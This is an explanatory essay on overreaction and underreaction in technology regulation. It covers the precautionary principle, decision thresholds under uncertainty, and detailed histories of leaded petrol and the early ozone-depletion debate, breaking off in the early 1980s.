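# Historical cases of overreaction and underreaction in technology regulation

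## Two ways to be wrong about a new technology

Governments usually have to decide how to treat a new technology before anyone knows how dangerous it is, and they can err in either direction. Overreaction means restricting a technology, or spending to guard against a hazard, more than the risk warranted. Underreaction means restricting or preparing too little, or too late, for a risk that proved real. Statisticians and regulators call an alarm about something harmless a false positive, and a failure to raise the alarm about something harmful a false negative. Overreaction mostly results in forgone benefits, the gains people lose when a useful technology is blocked, delayed or made more expensive. Underreaction results in illness, death and damage, and some of this harm is irreversible, meaning that changing the decision later cannot undo it, or can do so only over decades.

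Both errors come in degrees. A nuclear reactor can melt down, so a government that limits reactors is responding to a real hazard, and the dispute is over whether the limits were stricter than the hazard justified. Governments can also build resilience through measures that help a society detect, absorb and recover from harm without restricting the technology, such as disease surveillance or a stockpile of masks. A government can also underreact by neglecting these measures.

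Arguments over how cautious to be about artificial intelligence often draw on five historical episodes, because advanced AI has no track record of its own. People who want AI developed quickly point to nuclear power and genetically modified (GM) crops, where they think fear deprived the world of clean electricity and better harvests. People who want tighter control point to leaded petrol, ozone depletion and pandemic preparedness, where they think action came late despite early warnings. This sorting is open to dispute. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), a collection of case studies, classes lead in petrol as a false negative, but it puts GM crops and the Chernobyl and Fukushima accidents among emerging hazards to which regulators should apply the lessons of past neglect.

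### The precautionary principle

The best-known guide to choosing between the two errors is the precautionary principle, a family of rules which hold that a lack of full proof of harm is no reason to postpone protection. West German environmental policy in the 1970s rested on an early version, the *Vorsorgeprinzip*. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) reports variations in at least fourteen international documents. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) mentions more than twenty definitions and distinguishes three levels of strictness.

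The standard wording of the weak form is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Governments agreed that when serious or irreversible damage threatens, they should not treat a "lack of full scientific certainty" as grounds for putting off cost-effective steps to protect the environment. This commits a government to rather little, because it removes only one excuse for delay, and only when the damage would be grave and the remedy cost-effective.

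In 1998, scientists, lawyers and activists met at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, and wrote the statement usually cited as the strong form of the precautionary principle. They called for precautionary measures against any activity that threatens health or the environment, even before science has fully established cause and effect, and put the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity. They did not mention cost or say how serious the threat must be. Kaivanto's third level, the super-strong form, blocks an activity until scientists show that the damage will not occur. Read literally, this requires 100% certainty, a higher standard of proof than criminal courts use.

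Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, does not object to the weak form of the precautionary principle, but argues that the strong form forbids every option, including doing nothing, because every option carries risks. Slow drug approval protects patients from bad drugs but also keeps them from getting good ones. A ban on nuclear power probably means burning more coal. The expense of a rule may also do harm, since richer people tend to be healthier. Sunstein cites disputed estimates that one person dies for every $7 million, $15 million or $50 million that regulation costs.

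Sunstein gives the example of a proposed American limit on arsenic in drinking water that would have cost over $200 million a year. In the worst case, the older, looser limit might have been killing more than 100 people a year, but the new one might have saved as few as six. If every $7 million spent leads to one death, the spending could itself cause nearly 30 deaths a year. A regulator who must avoid every possible harm can neither adopt the limit nor reject it. Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems workable only because people look at one hazard at a time and mind a loss more than a missed gain.

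In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, Sachs replies that the strong form does not demand the elimination of all risk and does not ignore trade-offs. He reads it as shifting the burden of proof to firms, which must research the hazards of their products before harm occurs. That is a fair answer to who should pay for the research, but it leaves open how much proof is enough, and Sunstein's objection still applies there.

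### A threshold for restricting

A regulator can escape the paralysis by weighing the two errors against each other. Suppose a technology is harmful with probability p and otherwise harmless, and the government either restricts it or leaves it alone. C_over is the loss from restricting a harmless technology, and C_under is the loss from leaving a harmful one alone.

If the government restricts, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × C_over. If it leaves the technology alone, the expected loss is p × C_under. Restricting is the better bet when

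p × C_under > (1 − p) × C_over

Adding p × C_over to both sides gives p × (C_over + C_under) > C_over, so the government should act if p exceeds

p* = C_over / (C_over + C_under)

The threshold p* depends only on the ratio of the two losses. If they are equal, it is 50%. If the loss from underreaction is nine times the loss from overreaction, it is 10%. The strong precautionary principle amounts to treating C_under as infinite, which reduces p* to zero. Sunstein argues that C_over can include deaths too, and if both losses are treated as infinite, p* is undefined.

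Theorists of medical decision-making have the same rule for when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain, though doctors have not widely used it. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold probability of disease as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating the sick and H is the net harm of treating the healthy. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) applies the rule to suspected ovarian cancer. It assumes that 95% of women with a missed cancer die or suffer severe illness, compared with 15% of those whose cancer doctors catch, so catching it lowers the risk by 80 percentage points. It also assumes that surgery on a benign tumour does severe harm 5% of the time. The threshold is therefore 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%.

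Subtracting 15 from 95 matters for technology too. C_under should include only the damage that restriction would have prevented, which is usually less than the total damage the technology did.

The same example shows why the number of errors is a poor guide to the harm they do. At the 6% cut-off, the cancer model catches 98% of cancers but wrongly flags 39% of benign tumours. A cut-off of 31% makes the fewest mistakes overall, catching 88% of cancers and wrongly flagging 15% of benign tumours. Among 1,000 women, 410 of them with cancer, the lower cut-off produces roughly 240 errors and the higher one 140. By the estimates above, however, the 240 errors lead to about 18 deaths or severe complications and the 140 to about 44. A regulator whose false alarms far outnumber the real dangers it misses may therefore still have chosen the right threshold.

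Losses also build up over time. Let each one be a yearly cost multiplied by the number of years the error lasts. In an invented example, overreacting costs 2 units a year and lasts 40 years, while underreacting costs 50 a year and lasts 5. Then C_over is 80, C_under is 250, and

p* = 80 / (80 + 250) = 80/330, or about 24%

Now suppose the government notices the overreaction and corrects it after 5 years. C_over falls to 10, and

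p* = 10 / (10 + 250) = 10/260, or about 4%

The hazard is the same in both cases. The evidence needed to justify restriction dropped sixfold only because a mistaken restriction became easier to correct. So people who favour early restriction have as much reason as their opponents to want restrictions that come up for review. A long underreaction also lowers the threshold. If underreaction lasted 20 years at 50 a year and overreaction lasted the full 40, p* would be 80/1,080, or about 7%. Real errors have lasted for widely different lengths of time, for reasons discussed in a later section.

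### Putting numbers on the losses

Neither loss is recorded anywhere, so researchers estimate it by comparing what happened with a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened under a different decision. For an underreaction, they estimate how many people would have escaped harm had the restriction come earlier. For an overreaction, they estimate how much of the blocked technology people would have built, what it would have cost and what it would have replaced. The replacement matters because a reactor saves many lives through cleaner air if it replaces a coal plant, but far fewer if it replaces a hydroelectric dam. Estimates for overreactions are usually less reliable because the benefits never existed and can't be measured directly.

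Kaivanto adds that a ban, an emission limit and a warning label each cause different losses, so each has its own p*. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether precaution is justified before specifying the measure. He also includes the dangers that a restriction creates. When governments phased out ozone-depleting refrigerants, some of the substitutes warmed the climate, and he counts that warming as a loss from the phase-out whether or not the phase-out was needed.

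To combine deaths and money in one total, economists use the value of a statistical life, which they infer from what people pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, the value is $10 million, the amount they would together pay to prevent one expected death. (Sunstein's $7 million to $50 million is instead the amount of spending that might *cause* a death.) The value rises with income, so an estimate built on local figures gives a death in a poor country less weight than one in a rich country. Using one figure for the whole world can produce a very different total.

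Discounting shrinks future losses by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. At 3% a year, with each year's loss counted at the year's end, the loss from the 40-year overreaction in the example falls from 80 to about 46, and the loss from the 5-year underreaction falls from 250 to about 229. This lowers the threshold from 24% to 17%, which favours restriction. Discounting can have the opposite effect when a product causes cancers decades after exposure, because it then mainly shrinks C_under.

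These choices can easily change p* by a large amount. If the true C_over in the example were between half and double the estimate of 80, p* would be between 14% and 39%.

### Reasonable decisions that turn out wrong

Overreaction and underreaction, as defined here, depend on the true risk, which people often learn only later. A government can therefore overreact or underreact without having decided badly. Suppose the threshold for restricting a technology is a 24% chance of harm. If the best available evidence puts the chance at 30%, the government should restrict it, even though the technology will turn out to be harmless seven times in ten. If the evidence puts the chance at 10%, the government should leave it alone, even though people will be harmed one time in ten. With a threshold of 4% and a 10% chance of harm, restricting is justified, but nine restrictions in ten will look needless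 afterwards.

Each historical case therefore needs two verdicts, one on how it turned out and one on what officials had reason to believe when they decided. The second is harder to reach because a single outcome cannot show whether a 30% probability estimate was sound. But letters, reports and trial results from the period can show whether officials ignored evidence they already had, and if they did, a bad outcome cannot be excused as bad luck.

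### Waiting, learning and choices that cannot be undone

The threshold formula treats the decision as a single choice made today, but a government can often gather evidence first. *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds* (Kohn, 2009) sets out the medical version, in which the expected loss from testing is the loss from the test itself plus the expected loss from acting on its mistakes. In the invented example, with losses of 80 and 250, suppose a study costs 5 and gives the right answer 90% of the time whether the technology is harmful or harmless. The government should then commission the study if the chance of harm is between about 6% and 69%, leave the technology alone if the chance is lower, and restrict it at once if the chance is higher. If the study takes a year, during which a harmful technology causes a further loss of 50, the range narrows to between about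 7% and 47%.

Kaivanto reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. When the available science gives no way to distinguish harmful from harmless, his model reduces to comparing the two expected losses, as p* does. As the science improves, a middle range appears in which the best policy is to wait and monitor. He sees regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials of limited size and length, as a way to keep a new product in that range while evidence comes in.

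Waiting becomes more valuable when one of the options is irreversible. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) makes this point about developing wilderness. Preserved land can still be developed later, but development permanently destroys the wilderness. Preservation therefore has an extra value, which economists call quasi-option value, whenever people expect to learn more about what the land is worth.

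The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a forest. Keeping the forest permanently is worth 320 if it proves valuable and 60 if it does not. Keeping it for now and clearing it later is worth 140. If the odds are even, committing to keep it permanently is worth (320 + 60)/2, or 190. Waiting is worth (320 + 140)/2, or 230, because the owner clears the forest only if it does not prove valuable. Clearing it today is therefore justified only if that is worth more than 230, but an analyst who ignored the option to wait would set the threshold at 190. How much this matters in practice is unclear. Measured examples are scarce, and a study of Costa Rican forests cited by the OECD found that the effect was real but mattered less than getting the ordinary valuations right.

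Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) showed in *Scientific progress and irreversibility* that uncertainty combined with irreversibility does not always favour restriction. They studied a product whose damage accumulates with use, as carbon dioxide accumulates in the air, and compared two economies that differ only in how much scientists will learn about the damage later.

Expecting to learn more gives society reasons both to carry on and to cut back. Society can adapt once the facts are in, which is a reason to carry on for now ("learn then act"). But a society that plans to adapt will also take bigger risks later if the news is good, so it may want to cut back early to build up a cushion ("act then learn"). The second effect is stronger only if people's prudence, which measures how much more they save when their future income becomes less certain, exceeds twice their aversion to risk.

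With the most common textbook utility function, this condition holds only if the coefficient of relative risk aversion is below 1. Applied economists often assume something between 1 and 2. Above 1, the prospect of better science is a reason to restrict *less* today. The expected damage may still justify restriction, but "we will know more soon" is a weaker argument for early action than it sounds. Gollier and colleagues found much the same result whether or not society could later remove the substance from the environment. The forest differs because clearing it affects the future only by closing off a choice, while using a pollutant today also adds directly to tomorrow's damage.

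Restricting a technology can be irreversible too. Gollier and colleagues quote the economist Charles Kolstad's observation that a society which invests in pollution control, and then learns that the pollution was mild, cannot immediately recover the money it spent on equipment. The OECD makes a similar point about global warming, noting that both the warming and the cost of fighting it may be permanent. Building a plant ties up money and land for decades, while a long-lived chemical can keep affecting people downwind long after its release. The effects of a ban can also outlast its repeal, because by the time legislators lift it, engineers may have retired, suppliers may have closed, and the country may have built its infrastructure around something else.

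Kaivanto counts the value of future learning only in the loss from underreaction, arguing that a mistaken permission removes the chance to decide later with better science. The same reasoning applies to a mistaken ban if it prevents the trials or operating experience that would have shown the technology to be safe. A ban like that is more likely to last 40 years than 5. In the invented example, a 40-year ban requires a 24% chance of harm to justify it, compared with 4% for a 5-year ban.

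## Leaded petrol: why restriction took fifty years

Of the five cases, leaded petrol most easily fits the label of underreaction. It was introduced to stop engine knock. A petrol engine compresses fuel and air before a spark lights them, and higher compression gets more work out of each gallon. But at higher compression, ordinary petrol burned sixty or seventy times faster than it should. Drivers heard a knock, most often on hills, and the engine wasted energy and could be damaged.

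Charles Kettering's researchers at General Motors, among them Thomas Midgley, who later developed chlorofluorocarbons, spent years looking for a fuel additive. Iodine worked at about 3% of the mixture, aniline at about 2%, and tetraethyl lead, a liquid that dissolves in petrol, at about 0.08%. Burnt lead fouled the spark plugs, so the team added a bromine compound to carry the lead out through the exhaust and into the air. The leaded petrol went on sale in Dayton, Ohio, on 1 February 1923 under the brand name Ethyl.

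### What people knew in the 1920s

Physicians already knew that lead was a poison that builds up in the body. *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) dates a warning inside the US Public Health Service to October 1922, before leaded petrol went on sale.

The concentrated additive soon killed people who made it. It passed through the skin as well as the lungs, and its first symptoms differed from those of ordinary lead poisoning, so company doctors initially watched for the wrong signs. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, a 2022 review, reports that 80% of the affected workers at a refinery in Bayway, New Jersey, had convulsions and five died. Grace Burnham of the Workers' Health Bureau, a labour organisation, counted 11 deaths across the industry and, from the companies' own figures, 149 poisonings. The Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, set up by General Motors and Standard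 Oil of New Jersey, suspended sales on 5 May 1925.

There were other ways to stop engine knock. Kettering himself described a blend with 40% benzol, a coal-derived fuel, and said that alcohols also allowed high compression. He rejected iodine and aniline because nobody could get enough of them. Environmental History's *Ethyl lead gas history* accuses industry executives of falsely claiming that leaded petrol had no alternative. Lead was by far the most potent additive, though, so giving it up would have cost something. That cost should be measured against the next-best fuel or engine, which makes it smaller than the full saving the industry advertised.

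### The 1925 conference

The Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, called scientists, companies, health officials and unions to Washington on 20 May 1925. The U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference to Determine Whether or Not There Is a Public Health Question* (1925) record the argument almost word for word. Cumming began by telling the delegates that no federal law let him restrict leaded petrol, even if they found it harmful. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, remarked that the law would have covered it if it had been a food.

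Frank Howard, speaking for the companies, called the additive an "apparent gift of God" that might make a gallon of petrol go 50% or 100% further. He said the companies could not abandon it because of fears and would stop only on proof of harm. Earlier in the day Alice Hamilton of Harvard, the leading American expert on industrial poisons, had told the delegates that she knew of no lead trade that had been made entirely safe, and that nobody could supervise a whole country as a good employer supervises a factory. She asked the chemists to find a substitute. Britain had replaced a toxic aircraft solvent after 12 deaths in 1917, in the middle of a war.

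Joseph Aub, also of Harvard, thought that exhaust mattered more than the factories. He calculated that cars would scatter 50,000 tons of lead a year if all 15 billion gallons of petrol that Kettering expected Americans to burn in that time contained the additive. He did not claim to know that this would poison anyone.

Nicoll, New York State's health commissioner, proposed that distribution stop until a committee reported. The company's president objected that a formal demand would sound like a threat, since the company had already stopped by choice. The delegates compromised by praising the suspension as wise, which left the company free to end it. They also asked Cumming to appoint seven experts, and Burnham persuaded them to add a clause requiring public money for the study.

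### What the committee tested

The committee had about seven months, and it published its methods and results in the U.S. Public Health Service's *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926). Its investigators examined 252 men in Ohio, where leaded petrol had been on sale longest:

| Men examined | Number |
|---|---|
| Drivers using unleaded petrol | 36 |
| Drivers using leaded petrol | 77 |
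| Garage and filling-station workers handling unleaded petrol | 21 |
| Garage and filling-station workers handling leaded petrol | 57 |
| Workers in factories with a known lead hazard | 61 |

The study included factory workers to show that its tests could detect lead. Doctors measured lead in the men's faeces, counted "stippled" red blood cells (a sign that the body has absorbed lead) and looked for symptoms. Only the examiner who took each man's work history knew which group the man was in, which was a careful design for the time.

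The results for the two groups of drivers were practically identical. Garage workers who handled leaded petrol had absorbed somewhat more lead than those who did not. About 15% of them exceeded 0.3 milligrams of lead per gram of ash, compared with over 80% of the factory workers. The investigators found no clinical sign of poisoning in any man who used or handled the fuel.

The committee concluded that there were "at present no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded petrol, provided that states regulated its distribution. Its members acknowledged that they had examined few men, with a median exposure of about two years. They warned that wider use might create different conditions, or that small stores of lead in the body might eventually cause chronic disease, and they asked Congress to pay for further research.

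The sample of 134 drivers and garage workers using leaded petrol was too small to give much reassurance. If the fuel caused recognisable poisoning in one man in a hundred within two years, the chance of finding no case among 134 men would be 0.99 to the power 134, or about 26%. The investigators also examined only adult men fit enough to work, and no children, who turned out to be the most vulnerable.

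Sales resumed in 1926. The follow-up research also went ahead, but the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation paid for it, and the company's medical adviser, Robert Kehoe, carried it out at the University of Cincinnati in consultation with the Public Health Service. This undid the condition Burnham had won.

### Kehoe's rule on the burden of proof

Kehoe had said at the conference that the company would withdraw leaded petrol at once if anyone showed "an actual hazard" to the public, but that nobody should discard so useful a product on the basis of opinions. Writers on the history of lead often call this the Kehoe rule, or the Kehoe paradigm. It reverses the strong precautionary principle by making critics prove harm before anyone restricts a product.

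Kehoe's rule pushes the threshold p* towards one, whereas the strong precautionary principle reduces it to zero. Waiting until the probability of harm reaches 95% makes sense only if a needless restriction would be 19 times as bad as a missed hazard. Neither Kehoe nor Howard tried to show that. Howard said the companies could not "quite act on a remote probability", but whether a remote probability deserves action depends on how bad the harm would be.

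Kehoe did try to prevent poisoning. He got masks, ventilation and automatic machinery into the Dayton plant, where he reported no deaths after his arrival, and he defended the withdrawal of concentrated additive from filling stations. His rule also had an honest rationale, since anyone can raise a suspicion, but it was weak because it depended on who looked for the evidence.

In *An Appraisal of the Lead Hazards*, Kehoe, Thamann and Cholak describe studies of leaded petrol that their laboratory began in 1924. Bridbord and Hanson write in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead from Gasoline* (2009) that the lead industry was the main funder of research on lead and health for decades, and that some scientists could not publish without its approval. Nearly all the relevant studies before the early 1970s favoured the industry. Bridbord and Hanson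 drafted the rule that the industry fought, so they are not neutral, but Rosner and Markowitz also conclude that officials and scientists came under pressure in the 1920s to play down the danger.

The most damaging scientific error was to treat a small amount of lead in the body as normal. In 1925 Kehoe dismissed traces of lead in exposed people because he found similar amounts in people with no known exposure. Aub disagreed, saying that his team, using better methods, had found no lead in the excreta of normal people, and that most of the patients with lead in their bones had been exposed to it at work or elsewhere. The government committee then reported small amounts in its own laboratory staff and treated them as a baseline. If everyone carries some lead, a comparison of heavily and lightly exposed people can find little difference even when both groups are being harmed. According to LibreTexts'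 *Tetraethyllead*, Kehoe's laboratory later wrongly reported that people in non-industrial countries had blood lead similar to Americans'.

### Patterson's challenge and the first federal rule

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, challenged that baseline in the 1960s. Lead contamination had interfered with his attempts to date rocks, and he went on to compare recent snow and surface seawater with old ice and deep water. In 1965 he argued that industry, and petrol in particular, had raised lead in the environment and in human bodies far above natural levels, so the amounts Kehoe called "normal" were common but not natural. Later work has supported him. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* estimates that lead in airborne particles was 100 to 2,600 times the expected natural level when leaded petrol use peaked.

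Patterson had shown lead contamination, but not how much illness a given amount of petrol caused. When the new US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed a health limit in February 1972, it did not rely on his work. Bridbord and Hanson, EPA staff in their first jobs, feared that the industry's campaign against his work would cause a court to strike down the rule.

The EPA's first proposal relied on a statistical link between lead in air and lead in blood, and aimed to keep lead in city air below 2 micrograms per cubic metre. Critics pointed out that the studies behind it had not separated petrol from other sources of lead. The EPA then asked scientists seven questions and based its case on dust instead. Soil near busy roads contained thousands of parts per million of lead, and small children swallow dirt. Research around a smelter in El Paso, Texas, linked lead in soil and house dust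 to lead in the blood of children and young adults.

Some of the opposition came from inside government. The federal health department held that there was no firm evidence that lead from petrol harmed the general public. Many doctors feared that the campaign against leaded petrol would draw money away from removing lead paint, the known cause of the worst poisonings. The 1973 oil embargo made any rule that might increase crude oil use look reckless. A lawsuit by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, forced a decision, and in December 1973 the EPA ordered cuts intended to reduce lead emissions to 60–65% below 1971 levels by 1980.

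### Ethyl Corp. v. EPA

The manufacturers sued. In January 1975 a three-judge panel of the federal appeals court in Washington struck the rule down, but the full court upheld it in March 1976. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

The Clean Air Act of 1970 let the EPA control fuels whose emissions "will endanger" public health, which the companies read as requiring proof of actual harm. The majority held that danger means risk, so an agency can act before injuries are certain. It added that a smaller chance of a grave harm can endanger the public as much as a larger chance of a mild one, which is close to the threshold formula. The court did not adopt the strong precautionary principle, because the EPA still had to justify its conclusion from evidence and could not act on a bare possibility.

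The ruling ended the use of Kehoe's rule as the working standard for American fuel, half a century after the conference. Herbert Needleman had not yet published his best-known evidence.

### Needleman's study of children's teeth

Blood tests mainly reflect recent exposure to lead, but dentine accumulates it over years, so Needleman, a paediatrician and psychiatrist, collected milk teeth shed by schoolchildren in two Massachusetts towns. In 1979 he and his colleagues compared children whose teeth held the most lead with those whose teeth held the least. None had obvious poisoning. The high-lead group did worse on intelligence tests, after adjustment for factors such as the mother's intelligence. Teachers, who did not know the children's lead levels, more often described those with more lead as distractible or disorganised.

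An observational study like this can't rule out that poorer homes caused both the lead exposure and the lower scores. Critics also questioned how Needleman had chosen which children to include, and in the early 1990s they accused him of misconduct. Investigators found errors but not misconduct, and the link between lead and lower scores still held after reanalysis. By then other researchers had found similar effects in different groups of children, so the conclusion no longer depended on his data.

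The effect had been hard to see earlier partly because nearly every American child had blood lead above 10 micrograms per decilitre, the level that health officials later considered worrying. Researchers had no unexposed children to compare with exposed ones until the phase-down began to take effect.

### The American phase-down

New cars needed catalytic converters to meet limits on other pollutants, and lead disables a converter, so the EPA required filling stations to supply practically lead-free petrol, separately from its health rule. Leaded petrol would therefore have declined without the health rule as old cars were scrapped, but more slowly. Crediting the health rule with the whole fall in exposure would overstate its effect. It did protect people from the lead emitted by old cars still on the road, and it guarded against new engines that could meet the other limits while burning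 leaded fuel.

The cost predictions were mostly wrong. Industry witnesses had warned that as many as 50 refineries might fail, but Bridbord and Hanson know of one that closed, a small, old refinery, supposedly because of the lead rules. The share of children aged one to five with blood lead above 10 micrograms per decilitre fell by 98% between 1976–1980 and 1999–2002. Changes to food and paint contributed, but from 1976 to 1980 average blood lead fell almost in step with the amount of lead sold in petrol.

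In the early 1980s the Reagan administration considered loosening the limits. Joel Schwartz, an EPA analyst, instead helped produce a cost-benefit analysis that supported nearly eliminating lead, and the agency published the final version in 1985. It compared the cost to refiners of raising octane by other means with the benefits of removing lead, which included savings on children's medical care and remedial teaching, lower maintenance costs, and less damage from motorists putting leaded petrol in cars with catalytic converters. The benefits exceeded the costs even without counting lead's effect on adults' blood pressure, for which the evidence was newer and which would have added a great deal to the total. The agency removed most of the remaining lead soon afterwards, and Congress banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996.

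### Estimating the damage

To estimate how much IQ Americans lost to lead, McFarland and colleagues (2022) used national blood surveys and records of leaded petrol use to reconstruct the childhood exposure of people born in different years, then applied published estimates of how much IQ falls as blood lead rises. The estimated total is very large because a small loss per person adds up over a great many people.

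A shift of a few points also matters more at the extremes than it does on average. If IQ scores have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, about 2.3% of people score below 70. Lowering everyone's score by 3 points raises that share to about 3.6%, an increase of more than half. Attribution is the weakest step, because a blood test can't separate petrol lead from lead in paint, food or water. The sum is best read as the loss from all lead exposure in the leaded-petrol era, with petrol as a large part.

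Deaths are harder to estimate, since the people most exposed to traffic differ from others in income, smoking and health care. Hollingsworth and Rudik avoided this problem by studying American stock-car racing, which had an exemption to use leaded fuel long after ordinary motorists had stopped. They compared places near racetracks with other places, before and after the sport switched to unleaded, and found that deaths among elderly people fell near the tracks. This is much better evidence of cause than a simple correlation. Applying the result to everyday traffic in 1970 still requires assuming that a gram of lead does similar harm in both settings.

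Lead's effect on crime is the most disputed item, but the case against leaded petrol doesn't depend on it. Some economists argue that children exposed to lead grew up more impulsive, and that crime fell in the 1990s because exposure had fallen about two decades earlier. But the two trends may be unrelated, and journals favour striking results. Higney, Hanley and Moro (2022) combined the published estimates in a meta-analysis and corrected for this selective publication. The estimated effect shrank, leaving lead as a possible contributor to the fall in crime but not the main explanation.

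### What a regulator could have known

In 1925 a regulator could have known that lead accumulates and that the additive had killed workers. Aub's estimate of 50,000 tons was also available, though it proved low, as American cars were emitting 200,000 tons a year by the early 1970s. But nobody had evidence of harm to the public at the doses people would receive. Henderson calculated that someone spending ten hours in a busy street would inhale half a milligram of lead. That implies over 100 micrograms per cubic metre of air, about fifty times the limit the EPA later proposed, so he almost certainly overestimated the dose. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* recounts his more accurate prediction, made in April 1925, that poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in almost universal use before the government noticed.

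Restriction would also have been unusually cheap then. The companies had sold about 300 million gallons of leaded petrol in all, equal to 2.5% of what Americans burned in 1925, and carmakers had not yet redesigned their engines around it. Extending the suspension for a few years while independent researchers followed garage workers would have cost little, and the companies could have resumed sales if the results were good. Given what the committee knew, its advice to permit sales with limits and monitoring was still defensible, but letting the seller take over the monitoring was not.

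The committee had cleared a mixture containing about 3 grams of lead per gallon. By the early 1970s leaded petrol contained up to 4 grams, and cars were burning far more of it. The committee had asked Congress to fund further study in case conditions changed in this way.

By 1965 a regulator could have learned from Patterson's work that the industry's baseline was unsound. There was no proof that ordinary exposure damaged children, and no federal agency had a clear mandate to protect the public from environmental hazards until 1970. But the proof was missing because of earlier neglect, since a publicly funded study of children living beside main roads was possible well before then.

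By 1975 the case for restriction was strong by any reasonable standard. The EPA had evidence that lead disrupted the production of haem, a component of blood, at levels found in many city residents, and that lead from petrol reached children through dust. New cars needed unleaded fuel anyway, so a mistaken restriction would have cost less than before. The government acted around this time, but litigation delayed the rule until 1976.

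Officials therefore did underreact to leaded petrol, mostly in the decades after 1926. Their doubts about the 1925 warnings were reasonable, but they had very little reason to stop checking whether the warnings were right.

### The end of leaded fuel

Many poorer countries kept selling leaded petrol long after the United States had stopped. Algeria, the last country to use it in road vehicles, ended sales in 2021, almost a century after the first gallon went on sale in Dayton.

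Small piston-engined aircraft remain the main exception. Many of their engines need very high-octane fuel to prevent knocking, which can make an engine fail in flight. In 2023 the EPA formally found that lead from these aircraft endangers public health, which obliges the government to regulate it. But a 2024 law requires American airports that sold leaded aviation fuel to keep it available until the end of 2030, unless an approved unleaded replacement becomes available sooner.

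## Ozone depletion: from the 1974 warning to the 1987 treaty

Thomas Midgley, who had worked on the lead additive, later headed the General Motors team that developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in 1928. Refrigerators then used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison a household if they leaked. CFCs, which consist of carbon, chlorine and fluorine, do not burn and are barely toxic. By the early 1970s manufacturers also used them in spray cans, air conditioners, insulating foam and solvents. Governments agreed to restrict CFCs in the 1987 Montreal Protocol, thirteen years after a 1974 scientific paper warned about them, whereas they took about fifty years to restrict leaded petrol after the first warnings. People still disagree over whether the response to CFCs was slow.

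### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a molecule of three oxygen atoms. Sunlight constantly makes it in the stratosphere, mostly between 15 and 30 kilometres up, where it absorbs ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer and cataracts.

In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found CFCs in the air all over the Atlantic, in amounts close to everything that industry had ever released. He saw no conceivable hazard in this. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, wondered where the gas would end up. CFCs do not dissolve in rain or react with anything in the lower atmosphere, so they stay there for decades while winds slowly mix them upwards. Once they are above most of the ozone, they meet short-wave ultraviolet light strong enough to break off a chlorine atom. The atom then reacts in two steps:

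Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone, then passes it to a free oxygen atom. Together the two reactions give O₃ + O → 2 O₂, and the chlorine atom is free to react again. It can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules, by common estimates up to 100,000, before it leaves the stratosphere and rain washes it out. It spends much of its time bound in compounds that don't destroy ozone, such as hydrogen chloride, which slows the destruction.

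While studying rocket exhaust, Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone had already worked out the chain reaction by which chlorine destroys ozone. Molina and Rowland identified CFCs as a far larger source of chlorine, and in 1974 they predicted that continued use of CFCs would thin the ozone layer, though nobody had yet observed any loss.

### The aerosol ban

DuPont, the largest producer, promised in newspaper advertisements in 1975 to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone. Many Americans bought fewer spray cans without waiting for the evidence. Oregon passed a ban, and one large manufacturer of household products voluntarily stopped using CFCs. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences found the theory broadly sound but advised the government to wait up to two years before regulating. In 1978 federal agencies banned CFCs as a propellant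 in nearly all spray cans. Canada and some Nordic countries took similar steps.

Sprays accounted for roughly half of American CFC use and were easy to replace, because pumps, roll-on sticks and hydrocarbon propellants already existed and often cost less. Refrigerators and air conditioners had no comparable substitute. The threshold formula shows why a regulator might treat the two uses differently. Suppose a given quantity of CFCs does 20 units of damage if the theory is right, whatever its use. If replacing it in spray cans costs 1 unit, a ban is worthwhile once the probability that the theory is right exceeds 1/(1 + 20), or about 5%. If replacing it in refrigerators costs 10 units, the threshold is 10/(10 + 20), or about 33%.

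### The early 1980s

In 1977 Congress made further restriction legally easier. It told the EPA to control substances that "may reasonably be anticipated" to harm the stratosphere and endanger health, a lower bar than the "will endanger" wording in the leaded petrol case. In 1980 the EPA announced it was considering limits on the remaining uses. CFC producers and their customers formed a lobby, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, and the Reagan administration let the plan lapse. The European Community capped its production capacity and cut aerosol use by 30%, but the cap was well above actual production.

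The science also seemed to become less alarming. As laboratories remeasured the speeds of the reactions involved, the National Academy of Sciences revised its estimate of how much ozone would eventually disappear if emissions continued, from about 7% in 1976 to more than 15% in 1979, between 5% and 9% in 1982, and only 2% to 4% in 1984. Taken at face value, the 1984 estimate made a weaker case for regulation than the 1979 one. But such large changes in eight years were a reason to doubt the estimates, since they suggested that the models still lacked something important.

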